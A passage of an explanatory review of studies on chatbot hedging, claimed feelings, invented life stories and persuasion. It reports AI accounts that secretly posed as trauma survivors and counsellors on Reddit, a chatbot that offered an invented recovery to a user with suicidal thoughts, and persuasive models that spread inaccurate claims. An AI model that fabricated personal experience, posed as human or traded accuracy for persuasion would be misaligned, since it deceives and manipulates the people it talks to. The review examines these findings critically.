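| Description, with hedges from the model's estimate | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves about equally often. Naming the piece widened the gap between the two acceptance rates by about 21 points without expressing any doubt, because people could compare the named piece with their instruction. Well-placed hedges added about 16 points, making the gap roughly as large as it was for people who could see the board. For the wrong moves that carried a hedge, acceptance fell from 59% when the message only named the piece to 34% when it also hedged.

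Hedges based on the model's own estimate did worse. They appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. People became more cautious about both, but especially about the correct ones. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for the wrong moves and from 87% to 49% for the correct ones.

In the museum example, about 64% of all the study's moves were wrong, compared with 69% of the hedged moves, so a hedge hardly changed the chance of an error. The model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong on these moves.

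Participants noticed when the AI expressed doubt, but they couldn't tell how well placed the doubt was. They rated the AI's apparent confidence at 85.7 out of 100 without hedges, 58.5 with well-placed hedges and 56.6 with the model's own, less informative hedges.

Hedging some answers may also make the others look safe. When the hedges were based on the model's estimate, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves rose from 56% to 62%. The evidence is weak, because none of the changes from the description-only version was statistically significant. With the well-placed hedges, acceptance of unhedged wrong moves fell from 51% to 37%, perhaps because those participants became more careful in general.

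People also rated the version that helped them least as the smoothest to interact with. The original messages scored 4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.29 for well-placed hedges and 3.00 when people could see the board. A company that chose the most pleasant version would have picked the one in which users couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones.

Poelitz and colleagues describe Kim and colleagues' earlier experiment as showing that doubt reduced acceptance without improving accuracy, but the abstract of the Kim paper reports that accuracy improved. Both experiments are compatible with the idea that the benefit of expressing doubt depends on where it is placed. The puzzle study is limited because participants judged recordings and their choices had no effect on the game. The AI was also wrong far more often than most people would tolerate in an assistant.

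### How well models' doubt follows their errors

Hedging is useful only if a model's estimated uncertainty is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Poelitz and colleagues tested this in GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 by asking each model how likely each piece was to be the intended one. If the models had hedged whenever their uncertainty was above the median, they would have flagged 57% to 68% of their wrong moves, but also 41% to 48% of their right ones.

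GPT-5.5 had the best of these results when given images of the puzzle, hedging on 68% of its wrong moves and 41% of its right ones. If the leaflet writer's chatbot hedged at those rates and still got 80 of 100 dates right, a hedged date would have a 29% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one a 12% chance. The hedges would help somewhat, but the writer would have to check 46 dates to find about 14 errors.

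The models became more uncertain when instructions were vague, as they should. When the researchers instead added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose sharply but uncertainty hardly changed. The models often switched to a lookalike and remained confident. For the same reason, a chatbot that confused two museums with similar names might give the wrong opening date with no sign of doubt.

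A good estimate of uncertainty is useful only if the model expresses it. When given images of the puzzle, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Every model expressed doubt in general terms in fewer than 1% of cases.

The choice of words adds another difficulty. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) examined whether a model uses phrases such as "I think" with a steady meaning, even if people would understand them differently. They had 13 models answer questions from 11 datasets several times and used the consistency of each model's answers as a stand-in for its inner confidence. They then calculated the average consistency for each phrase.

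Liu and Cohan found that a hedging phrase's meaning was fairly stable within one kind of task but shifted between tasks, and that most phrases covered only a narrow range of confidence. Much of the apparent consistency in how models ranked the phrases across tasks came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When unhedged answers were left out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For models like these, whether an answer is hedged may be informative, but the choice between "probably" and "I believe" means little.

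In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) measured the gap between the confidence readers would take from a model's wording and the model's actual accuracy. In free-form answers from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the gap averaged 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that always sounded 50% sure would have a gap of at most 0.50.

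Italian and Hindi speakers read weak expressions of certainty as more confident than speakers of the other five languages did, while Japanese speakers read strong expressions as less confident. Seven to ten people rated each phrase, so these comparisons are rough, but they suggest that translating a well-chosen hedge could change how much people rely on the answer.

### Training models to express doubt

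Training can help a model express its own uncertainty more accurately. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026), models learned to attach a confidence score to each sentence. They earned a reward when the score matched how consistently they gave the same answer, and a larger one when they also predicted how close the match would be. Other rewards encouraged correct answers and scores that reflected whether an answer was correct.

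On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Much larger models, including GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), scored lower even with special instructions. The improvement carried over to ten sets of questions, although the models had trained on only one.

The target was consistency, however, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it gives 1931 every time because it has confused two museums, a high confidence score matches the model's consistency but misleads the writer. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how well the models' consistency predicted whether their answers were right, using the Brier score, an average squared error in which lower is better. The score fell from 0.33 to 0.26 for Llama and from 0.31 to 0.19 for Qwen. Simpler training without the reward for self-prediction gave Llama a better Brier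 score, 0.20, but a worse match with its own consistency, 0.77.

The trained models expressed their uncertainty as numbers, and a second model then rewrote their answers with phrases of doubt to match. Scores barely changed after this step, at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Phrases added this way are hardly spontaneous admissions, but they follow the first model's uncertainty much more closely than the hedges it wrote before training.

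## Claimed feelings and invented life stories

Researchers can compare a chatbot's expressions of doubt with its errors, but there is no life history to compare with a claim like "I've been through that too". A language model has had no childhood, job or illness, so the claim is false. Claims about feelings are harder to judge. Anthropic's researchers found emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these don't show whether the model feels anything.

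Claimed feelings and invented life stories both belong to the vulnerable style. When people know they are talking to an AI, this style can make them feel closer to the AI, but it can also make the AI seem fake, and it doesn't reliably increase their trust in the AI's information. There is less evidence about people who take the AI for a human. The best-known experiment, on Reddit, found AI comments very persuasive but did not test whether the invented life stories in them helped.

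### One confidence in return for another

When someone confides in us, we tend to confide something in return. Psychologists call this reciprocal self-disclosure. For example, if a colleague mentions that she nearly failed her probation, it is easier to admit that you are worried about yours.

Researchers saw the same pattern long before today's chatbots. In 2000, Youngme Moon found that people revealed more about themselves after a computer had disclosed something first, as *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026) recounts. In 2020, Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues found that users disclosed more when a chatbot did so too. Later work suggested that the benefits depend on whether the disclosure is relevant and seems appropriate.

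Oh and colleagues tested the effect of relevance using GPT-4o in conversations about work. Each participant first described a worry, such as an uncertain career. One version of the chatbot only discussed the worry. A second could add brief, generic remarks such as "I've felt that too". For a third group, the system invented five characters who had faced a similar problem, and each participant chose one to talk to. In the paper's example, the character writes, "I remember feeling overwhelmed at my own job a few years ago", and recommends short walks.

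The 57 people who talked to an invented character reported more rapport than the other 113, especially in how relevant they found the conversation and how much of a bond they felt. Generic remarks increased rapport only slightly. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that letting participants pick the character may have increased the effect.

When the invented character had just made a deep disclosure, the user's next message contained one 62.0% of the time, compared with 24.9% after the character's other messages. With generic remarks, there was almost no difference (42.5% and 45.4%).

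These figures don't show that the character made people confide more overall. Users of the plain chatbot confided in 37.7% of their replies, well above 24.9%. If s is the share of the character's messages that contained a deep disclosure, the overall rate for its users would be

24.9% + s × 37.1 points,

which exceeds 37.7% only if s is above about 35%. Some conversations may also have had intimate stretches in which both sides disclosed more, without either causing the other to.

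Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) compared invented personal disclosures with real ones in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. University students answered eight questions in writing and, after each, read a partner's answer to the same question. The partner was either a real student or a character invented by PaLM 2, an older Google model. The researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance, although participants thought the exchange was live.

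When the questions were personal, people who believed their partner was human rated their closeness to the invented students at an average of 4.48 on a nine-step scale, compared with 3.85 for the real ones. The invented students had no advantage in small talk. PaLM 2's personal answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and people felt closer to partners who used more of these words (r = .24). Kleinert and colleagues suggest that self-disclosure explains the model's advantage.

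That explanation is plausible but uncertain. The answers to the personal questions came from only six real and six invented students. The correlation pooled all twelve, so anything else people liked about the model's answers could have produced it. Counting emotional words also can't distinguish a painful admission from a stock phrase.

Labeling the partner as an AI weakened the effect but did not remove it. Averaged over real and invented answers, closeness was 3.72 when the researchers said the partner was an AI and 4.17 when they said it was human. Even with the AI label, closeness rose by about a point during the exchange.

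Interviews help explain why people confide in something they know is a machine. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) spoke to 21 US users who had all found a chatbot empathic at some point. Most said an AI can't share feelings or care about anyone, yet almost all said they told it more when it seemed empathic, sometimes about grief or trauma. One man found it easier to share personal things because a computer program couldn't make him feel embarrassed.

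A few people also assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would protect their data better, although a kind manner is no evidence of that. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 people who regularly used AI for emotional support and concluded that its positive, personalised language seemed to discourage them from remembering that it was a machine. When a chatbot invents its confidences, the exchange is unequal because the user reveals something real, which a company may store.

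### A chatbot that claims to have recovered

People with an illness often value advice from someone who has had it. Some programmes for eating disorders therefore pair patients with recovered mentors, but suitable mentors are scarce, and the work can bring back their own symptoms. *Collective Voice* (Choi, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a chatbot could provide similar support.

The researchers recruited 26 women from online support communities for people with eating disorders. Each woman used two GPT-4 chatbots for ten days each, in random order. One, RecoveryTeller, wrote as someone who had fully recovered and told a short story about its past before giving advice. The other, WellnessBot, gave similar advice as an ordinary mentor with no such past. They told participants beforehand that RecoveryTeller was a chatbot and that its experiences were simulated.

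They also checked that RecoveryTeller and WellnessBot gave similar help by having both answer 73 Reddit posts about eating disorders. Two coders independently found information or advice in 62 and 67 of RecoveryTeller's replies, and in 63 and 67 of WellnessBot's. Both coders found first-person stories in 68 of RecoveryTeller's replies, but in at most one of WellnessBot's.

After using both chatbots, the women compared them:

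| Which chatbot did better on ... | RecoveryTeller | WellnessBot | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Bond | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Willingness to communicate | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Informational support | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Trust | 7 | 5 | 14 |

Only the result for bond is clear. If the women who expressed a preference had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least as uneven as the 18 to 2 for bond would happen about once in 2,500 tries. A split at least as uneven as the 11 to 6 for information would happen about one time in three, so the lower rating for information is tentative. Overall, 13 women preferred WellnessBot and 9 preferred RecoveryTeller.

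The interviews give better evidence that emotional trust and trust in information can differ. One woman said she could lean on RecoveryTeller because it had gone through the illness, but she trusted it less for expert information. Another trusted it less because it kept stressing that it had been through exactly what she had. A third asked for details, got vague answers and began to doubt that it understood. The answers were vague partly because Choi and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to leave out weights and other specifics that might trigger symptoms.

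Other women who felt close to the chatbot did come to believe that its experiences were real. One told it, "Because your advice comes from your experience, it feels more genuine", although the researchers had told her that the experience was simulated.

Many participants reconciled these ideas by supposing that the stories came from real people who had recovered. One thought the developers had built RecoveryTeller by collecting data from such people. Choi and colleagues call this perception "embedded authenticity". It may be partly right, since GPT-4 has presumably learned from recovery stories online. But the researchers had no vetted collection of stories for it to draw on, and the model made up its experiences as it wrote. When RecoveryTeller wrote that a method had worked for it, the method may never have worked for anyone. People who are told that a story is simulated still don't know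 what its advice is based on.

Invented life stories matter most when the user is in crisis. When one participant mentioned suicidal thoughts and asked whether RecoveryTeller had had them too, it replied that it had been through the same struggles and that music and writing had healed it. Two researchers checked the conversations every day and saw no reply that encouraged self-harm, but this reply presented an invented recovery as evidence of what helps.

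Several women also said that the stories brought hope or made relapses feel like a normal part of recovery. But for one woman, hearing from someone who had already recovered made her own recovery feel more distant.

### When empathy seems fake

Most chatbots make smaller claims than RecoveryTeller did, such as being sorry to hear about a problem. *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* (Seitz, 2024) tested whether even these claims can seem insincere.

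In the first experiment, 355 people imagined having chest pain and described it to a medical chatbot. The chatbot followed a fixed script and did not use a language model. Its four versions differed only in a few added sentences. One version claimed to empathize with the user ("I can empathize well with your situation now"), and another said it felt sorry for them. A third offered help ("I will give my best to help you"), and the last added nothing.

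All three kinds of sentence made the chatbot seem warmer but less authentic. Seitz measured authenticity by asking participants whether the chatbot was faking its identity or faking its behaviour to please users. In a second experiment, with 345 people, the chatbot had a name and a photograph of a doctor. In a third, 361 people watched a recorded text chat between a patient and a human doctor. The table shows the average authenticity scores.

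| Added sentences | Plain chatbot | Chatbot with name and photo | Human doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.45 | 4.97 | 5.08 |
| Offering help | 4.90 | 4.82 | 5.02 |
| Feeling sorry for the user | 4.55 | 4.22 | 4.96 |
| Feeling with the user | 4.42 | 4.19 | 5.20 |

Claims of feeling lowered both chatbots' scores by about 0.75 to 1 point. Offers of help had a smaller effect, which was not significant for the chatbot with a name and photo. None of the sentences made a significant difference for the human doctor. Seitz explains this by saying that people don't believe a chatbot can feel, so its sympathy seems put on. The comparison with the doctor is imperfect because it comes from a separate experiment in which people watched a chat instead of taking part in one.

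Empathy had no overall effect on trust in any of the experiments. For the chatbots, gains in warmth and losses in authenticity roughly cancelled out. In the first experiment, claiming to feel with the user raised warmth by 0.68 points, and each point of warmth went with 0.36 points more trust. It lowered authenticity by 1.02 points, and each point of authenticity went with 0.28 points of trust:

- through warmth: 0.68 × 0.36 ≈ +0.24
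- through authenticity: −1.02 × 0.28 ≈ −0.29

The links to trust are only correlations, as in Sun and Wang's analysis. But the example shows how researchers who measured only trust could conclude that empathy had no effect.

By contrast, *Designing Authentic Customer-Chatbot Interactions*, a survey of 396 people, found that empathy was the strongest predictor of how authentic a customer-service chatbot seemed, ahead of humanness and warmth.

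The difference in study design could be enough to explain this disagreement. Seitz randomly assigned people to read empathic sentences or not, whereas the survey correlated people's ratings of a chatbot's empathy with their ratings of its authenticity. People who like chatbots may rate them highly on everything. Seitz found this pattern too. Although empathic sentences lowered authenticity ratings in the experiment, people with a better opinion of medical chatbots rated them as both warmer and more authentic.

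The two studies may also have examined different kinds of empathy. Seitz's least authentic chatbots claimed to have an inner state. Cao and colleagues' interviewees used the word more broadly, for a chatbot that understood their situation in depth, remembered details, gave practical advice or disagreed when it should. A customer might call a chatbot empathic for recognizing that a missing parcel was a birthday present, even if it never claimed to feel anything.

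Seitz's script may have increased the loss of authenticity. Participants answered many of the questions by pressing buttons, and "I can well understand your concerns" is likely to sound insincere after that. A language model that responds to what the user has written might lose less authenticity. An experiment could test this by varying claims of feeling separately from signs of understanding.

The interviews by Cao and colleagues suggest that sympathy is especially unwelcome when it replaces help. A few participants (no more than five of the 21) described chatbots that failed at a task and then responded to the user's frustration instead of the error. One said, "It comes across as skipping over the issue", and called this manipulative. Another said that such a reply would make her less open. With so few participants reporting this, the finding needs to be tested in experiments, but it fits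 Seitz's result that offers of help seemed less fake than claims of feeling.

### AI accounts posing as people on Reddit

On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind, even partly. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts to join these discussions. Some accounts claimed to be people with particular jobs, backgrounds or traumas.

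According to the study's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of comment. For generic comments, the models received only the post. For personalised ones, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas, to match the community's style. In each case, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model chose one through a knockout contest.

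The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. After leaving out posts that were later deleted, the researchers analysed 478.

| Type of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community style | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The personalised comments also had a higher success rate than 99% of the forum's regular commenters. According to the extended abstract, no user raised the concern that AI might have written the comments.

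The human baseline is an average of everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who put little effort into their replies. Each AI comment, by contrast, was selected from 16 candidates. Human commenters also chose which posts to answer, and the system skipped posts that required recent knowledge. The researchers checked whether the AI accounts' quick replies explained the difference and found that they didn't. The results show that this system did far better than the typical commenter, but not how well a careful person would have done with 16 drafts to choose from.

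### Did the invented stories help?

The extended abstract doesn't mention invented life stories. The evidence for them comes from the comments, which Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of these comments. In 42.9%, the account claimed an identity of its own. This category covers professions such as lawyer or trauma counsellor, experiences such as being a survivor or a veteran, and much milder claims such as being a political centrist, so the share with an invented trauma must be smaller. Appeals to first-hand experience appeared in 64.7% of the comments.

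On a forum like this, such a story can work as evidence, because someone who writes about their own abuse knows the subject firsthand and risks something by admitting it. An AI account has no such experience and risks nothing by claiming it, but readers who believe it is a person do not know this.

That gives a reason to expect the stories to persuade, but the experiment can't show whether they did. The researchers randomised what information the models received and how one of them was trained, but not whether a comment contained a life story. A model may have invented stories more often on topics where people are easier to persuade. The released comments also aren't labelled by condition.

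Comparing the conditions does not help either. If matching the invented identity to the reader were important, personalised comments should have done clearly better than generic ones, which the models wrote knowing only the reader's post. The difference was 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly −7 to +9 points if the three groups were about equal in size, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Even a precise estimate of no difference would not answer the main question, because generic comments could also contain invented stories.

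Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI comments relied more on outside sources and less on personal experience than human counter-arguments on the forum did. This counts against the stories as the main explanation, because human commenters should have had the advantage if personal stories won deltas. The evidence is only indirect, since people's stories differ from the models' in many ways. A direct test would be to show the same argument, with and without the story, to readers who had agreed to take part.

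### The objections and the outcome

The forum's moderators and users objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, used AI without disclosing it, adopted false identities and profiled users from their posting histories. Jaidka and Ahmed note that the models behind at least some of the accounts were instructed to disregard ethical implications.

In the extended abstract, the researchers defend the study by arguing that earlier experiments relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed, so it was unclear whether the results applied to real discussions. They also point to safeguards: the university's ethics committee had approved the study, a team member had reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content, and they planned to tell the community afterwards.

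The first argument has some force, because people may respond differently to a comment if they know an AI wrote it. But it justifies at most hiding the AI's involvement. None of the three conditions required an account to pose as a survivor or a trauma counsellor. And if a researcher reviewed every comment, researchers let the invented identities through.

A later experiment shows that researchers can test hidden persuasion on enrolled participants. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants used either an ordinary chatbot or one secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, the secret arguments had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Participants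 knew they were using a chatbot but didn't know its aim, so the result doesn't contradict the one from Reddit, but it does suggest that secrecy alone adds little persuasive power.

The Zurich researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the preprint was taken down, and the principal investigator received a formal warning.

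## Do warm or plain assistants persuade more?

Unlike the Reddit experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) separated manner from argument by giving four versions of an assistant the same points to make. The plain version, with no added warmth or personal references, was the most persuasive. Larger experiments on politics and conspiracy theories also suggest that chatbots persuade mainly through the information they supply. A sincere manner may still help, but a chatbot can change minds in a short conversation without any special effort to seem sincere.

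### Four assistants and a flood barrier

The 407 participants, all from the UK, read about Harborview, a fictional city at risk of flooding that was considering a system of automatic barriers. A group of experts had recommended a budget that would cover the project's risks but leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the expert evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant that ran on GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again.

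Every version of the assistant used the same prepared arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant was instructed not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts, but it ended each answer by encouraging the participant to re-evaluate the budget. Because the city was fictional, participants had no earlier opinion about it, and there was no right answer.

The warm versions opened with praise such as "Great question" and added emojis. The tailored versions said they would explain things in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies, then used matching analogies. For a nurse, for example, they might have compared flood risk to triage.

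Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion by how much confidence in the experts fell. The table gives the average fall in points, adjusted for participants' personality, AI use and familiarity with AI.

| | Not tailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 11.75 | 4.16 |
| Warm tone | 4.04 | 8.15 |

The paper's main statistical model takes the neutral, untailored assistant as its baseline. Warmth alone made the assistant 7.16 points less persuasive, and tailoring alone made it 7.06 points less persuasive. If the two losses had simply added up, the warm, tailored assistant would have scored 14.22 points below the baseline, so people would have ended up more confident in the experts than before. But the model also includes an interaction of 11.25 points, which applies only when both features are present:

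−7.16 − 7.06 + 11.25 = −2.97

The combination therefore recovered most of the loss and ended about 3 points below the baseline. The table shows a slightly larger gap of 3.60 points because the main model also holds participants' trust ratings constant. That gap is not significant (p = .285), so the combination may have been just as persuasive as the plain version.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the effect of warmth without tailoring runs from a loss of 14.3 points to a loss of 1.1. Averaged over the tailored and untailored versions, warmth made no significant difference (p = .431). The effects found were smaller than those the study had an 80% chance of detecting, and significant results from a study of that size tend to overstate the true effect. The interaction was about as small as the one Sun and Wang found, so the study needs repeating with more people.

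### Why the plain version might have done better

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the plain assistant seemed cold but competent, a combination that earlier research found persuasive when people want to be accurate. Emojis may also have made the warm versions seem less competent, as they can in formal settings. Neither explanation has direct support, because the researchers didn't ask how competent the assistant seemed.

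Praise and personal references did better together than either did alone. This counts against another possible explanation, that these cues revealed an intention to persuade, because the theory about sales tactics predicts the most suspicion when several such cues occur together. The researchers propose that references to someone's hobbies suit a chatty assistant but seem out of place in a neutral one. That would explain the pattern, but they thought of it after seeing the results and didn't ask whether the answers felt natural or manipulative.

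Tailoring may also have diluted the arguments. It added about 21 words, none of them about the budget, to answers that otherwise averaged 98. However, it added just as many words to the warm answers without making the assistant less persuasive.

The result applies to a narrow kind of warmth, since an adviser can also be warm without emojis, for example by acknowledging that the choice between flood protection and other services is hard. Participants rated the warmth of the neutral versions at 4.49 out of 7 and that of the warm versions at 5.41, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly assistant with a more effusive one. Yazan and colleagues recommend that future studies express warmth through empathy and responsiveness.

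### Opinions, decisions and trust

The assistant's style affected confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on decisions. Of the 291 people who first approved the budget, 166 (57%) rejected it after talking to the assistant. This share ranged from 54% to 60% across the four versions. Only 11 of the 116 people who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it.

A shift of a few points in confidence may be too small to change a yes-or-no answer. Participants also had nothing to lose from the decision, so they may not have felt very unsure about it. In *The Decision to Verify*, the same three researchers found that warmth made people more likely to accept an AI's answers mainly when those people were uncertain.

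Every participant talked to an assistant, so it is unclear how many of the 166 changed their minds because of it. Some might have switched because the researchers asked the same question twice, or because the budget seemed too large on a second look. The assistant probably had a substantial effect, since so few people switched in the opposite direction, but measuring that effect would require a group without an assistant.

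The paper also concludes that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert. The study's design doesn't support this, because the assistant had several advantages besides being an AI. The experts made their case first, in a written assessment. The assistant spoke last and answered questions, and nobody replied on the experts' behalf. A human critic in the same position might have been equally persuasive.

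Participants also rated their emotional trust, meaning how secure and comfortable they felt relying on the assistant, and their "competent trust". The three items for competent trust were about whether the assistant was unbiased, honest and had integrity, so this measure is closer to perceived authenticity than its name suggests. The plain assistant had the highest average on these items, 5.09 out of 7 against 4.79 to 4.87 for the others, but neither warmth nor tailoring significantly changed either kind of trust.

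Individual differences in trust did correlate with persuasion. Confidence in the experts fell by 3.48 points more for each extra point of competent trust, and by 2.94 points less for each extra point of emotional trust. Only competent trust predicted whether people rejected the budget. However, participants gave these ratings after deciding, so being persuaded may have led some of them to rate the assistant as honest. Participants who said they knew more about AI rated its honesty lower but were more likely to follow it.

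### A gloomy fundraiser

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, trust and behaviour again moved in different directions. Its 360 participants chatted for three minutes with a version of GPT-4o that was raising money for a fictional wildlife charity, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

People found the pessimistic fundraisers less trustworthy and less competent than the optimistic ones, yet tended to give them more. The difference in donations explained only about 1% of the variation and just missed the usual threshold for significance (the printed statistic corresponds to p = .053). Donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities as a whole.

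Among individuals, though, more trust went with larger gifts. Each extra point of trust went with €0.97 more and each extra point of competence with €0.92 more. Pessimism lowered the two ratings by 0.22 and 0.37 points, so a simple prediction would be:

(0.22 × €0.97) + (0.37 × €0.92) ≈ €0.55 less for the pessimistic fundraisers.

Donations moved slightly in the opposite direction. A company that tested only whether trusting users gave more would have wrongly concluded that it should make its fundraiser more trustworthy.

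The researchers suggest that the pessimistic chatbots made people feel bad and that people gave money to feel better. Participants did report a worse mood after talking to these chatbots, but they rated their mood after donating, so the study can't show whether donating improved it. A simpler explanation is that the chatbots gave people different reasons to donate. The pessimistic ones had instructions to talk about loss and death and never mention hope, while the optimistic ones told success stories. Hearing that animals are dying gives people a stronger reason to donate than hearing that things are going well, whatever they think of the speaker.

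### What makes political chatbots persuasive

The largest study of persuasion by chatbots also suggests that they persuade through content. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. Unlike the flood-barrier study, it had a control group with no persuasive conversation.

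The researchers randomly assigned the models different instructions. When told only to be as persuasive as possible, models moved opinions by 8.34 points more than in the control group. When told to use plenty of facts and evidence, they moved opinions by 10.60 points. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, which focus more on the listener, did significantly worse than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing means drawing out the person's views before offering arguments, and moral reframing means tying the argument to the person's values.

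Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. They assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims, so something else about the conversations with more claims could have contributed. The estimated correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

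Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64) in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, compared with a seven-point loss in the flood-barrier study by Yazan and colleagues. The two studies personalised different things. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information such as a person's existing opinion and the reasons for it, which could help the models choose better arguments. Yazan and colleagues kept the arguments the same and changed only how the assistant presented them.

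Training made a bigger difference than personalisation for some models. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose each reply from at least 12 candidates. This added 2.32 points for two open models but 0.63 for commercial ones. Training the open models to imitate earlier successful conversations added 0.26 points, which was not significant. In *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) credit both kinds of training with gains of up to 51%, but the paper's results support only the reward model.

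### The cost in accuracy

The more persuasive conversations were often less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues also found lower accuracy when they trained models for warmth. Across the political study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when its instructions emphasised facts and 78% of the time otherwise. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

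Hackenburg and colleagues also picked out the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, its training and its instructions. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained 22.1 checkable claims each, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. A participant in one of them therefore read roughly six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

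The inaccuracies may be a side effect of making so many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. Telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Either way, an answer full of figures looks well researched, and few people will check twenty claims in a nine-minute conversation.

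### Removing the facts

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested more directly what persuades people, by removing one element at a time from conversations about conspiracy theories. Participants described a theory they believed, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4.

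| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary persuasive conversation | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| No evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence or reasoned argument did clearly worse. That version instead used many more stories and metaphors and appealed more to empathy. These may have had some effect, but in the second experiment even people who discussed an unrelated topic lowered their belief by 1.4 points.

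The version with short answers complicates the idea that more claims mean more persuasion. It made 17.7 claims per conversation, against 26.2 in the ordinary version. If each claim added 0.30 points, the short version should have been about 2.6 points less persuasive. It was slightly more persuasive, but not significantly so. A few claims that address a believer's reasons may persuade more than many that don't. The 0.30 figure also might not carry over between political opinions and conspiracy theories, because the two are so different.

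Trust in AI made persuasion somewhat easier but was not necessary for it. Pooling three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that the conversation lowered belief by 2.13 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, it still lowered belief by 10.7 points more than a conversation about something else.

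The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so friendliness might still have a smaller effect. Calling the exchange a debate changed what participants expected, but the researchers did not make the chatbot itself less friendly. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single message written for the participant had about 79% of the conversation's effect, so most of the persuasion did not require rapport built over several turns. Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger benefit from conversation, which was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message, but conversation also lets a chatbot answer objections and add information.

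### Adding rapport

Few experiments have varied rapport directly. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) came close, in a study of 480 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing site. One chatbot tried to persuade participants to eat more healthily. In three of the four groups, a second chatbot, Yuu, joined the conversation as a fellow listener. In two of those three, Yuu first had a friendly chat with the participant, expressing empathy and talking about itself.

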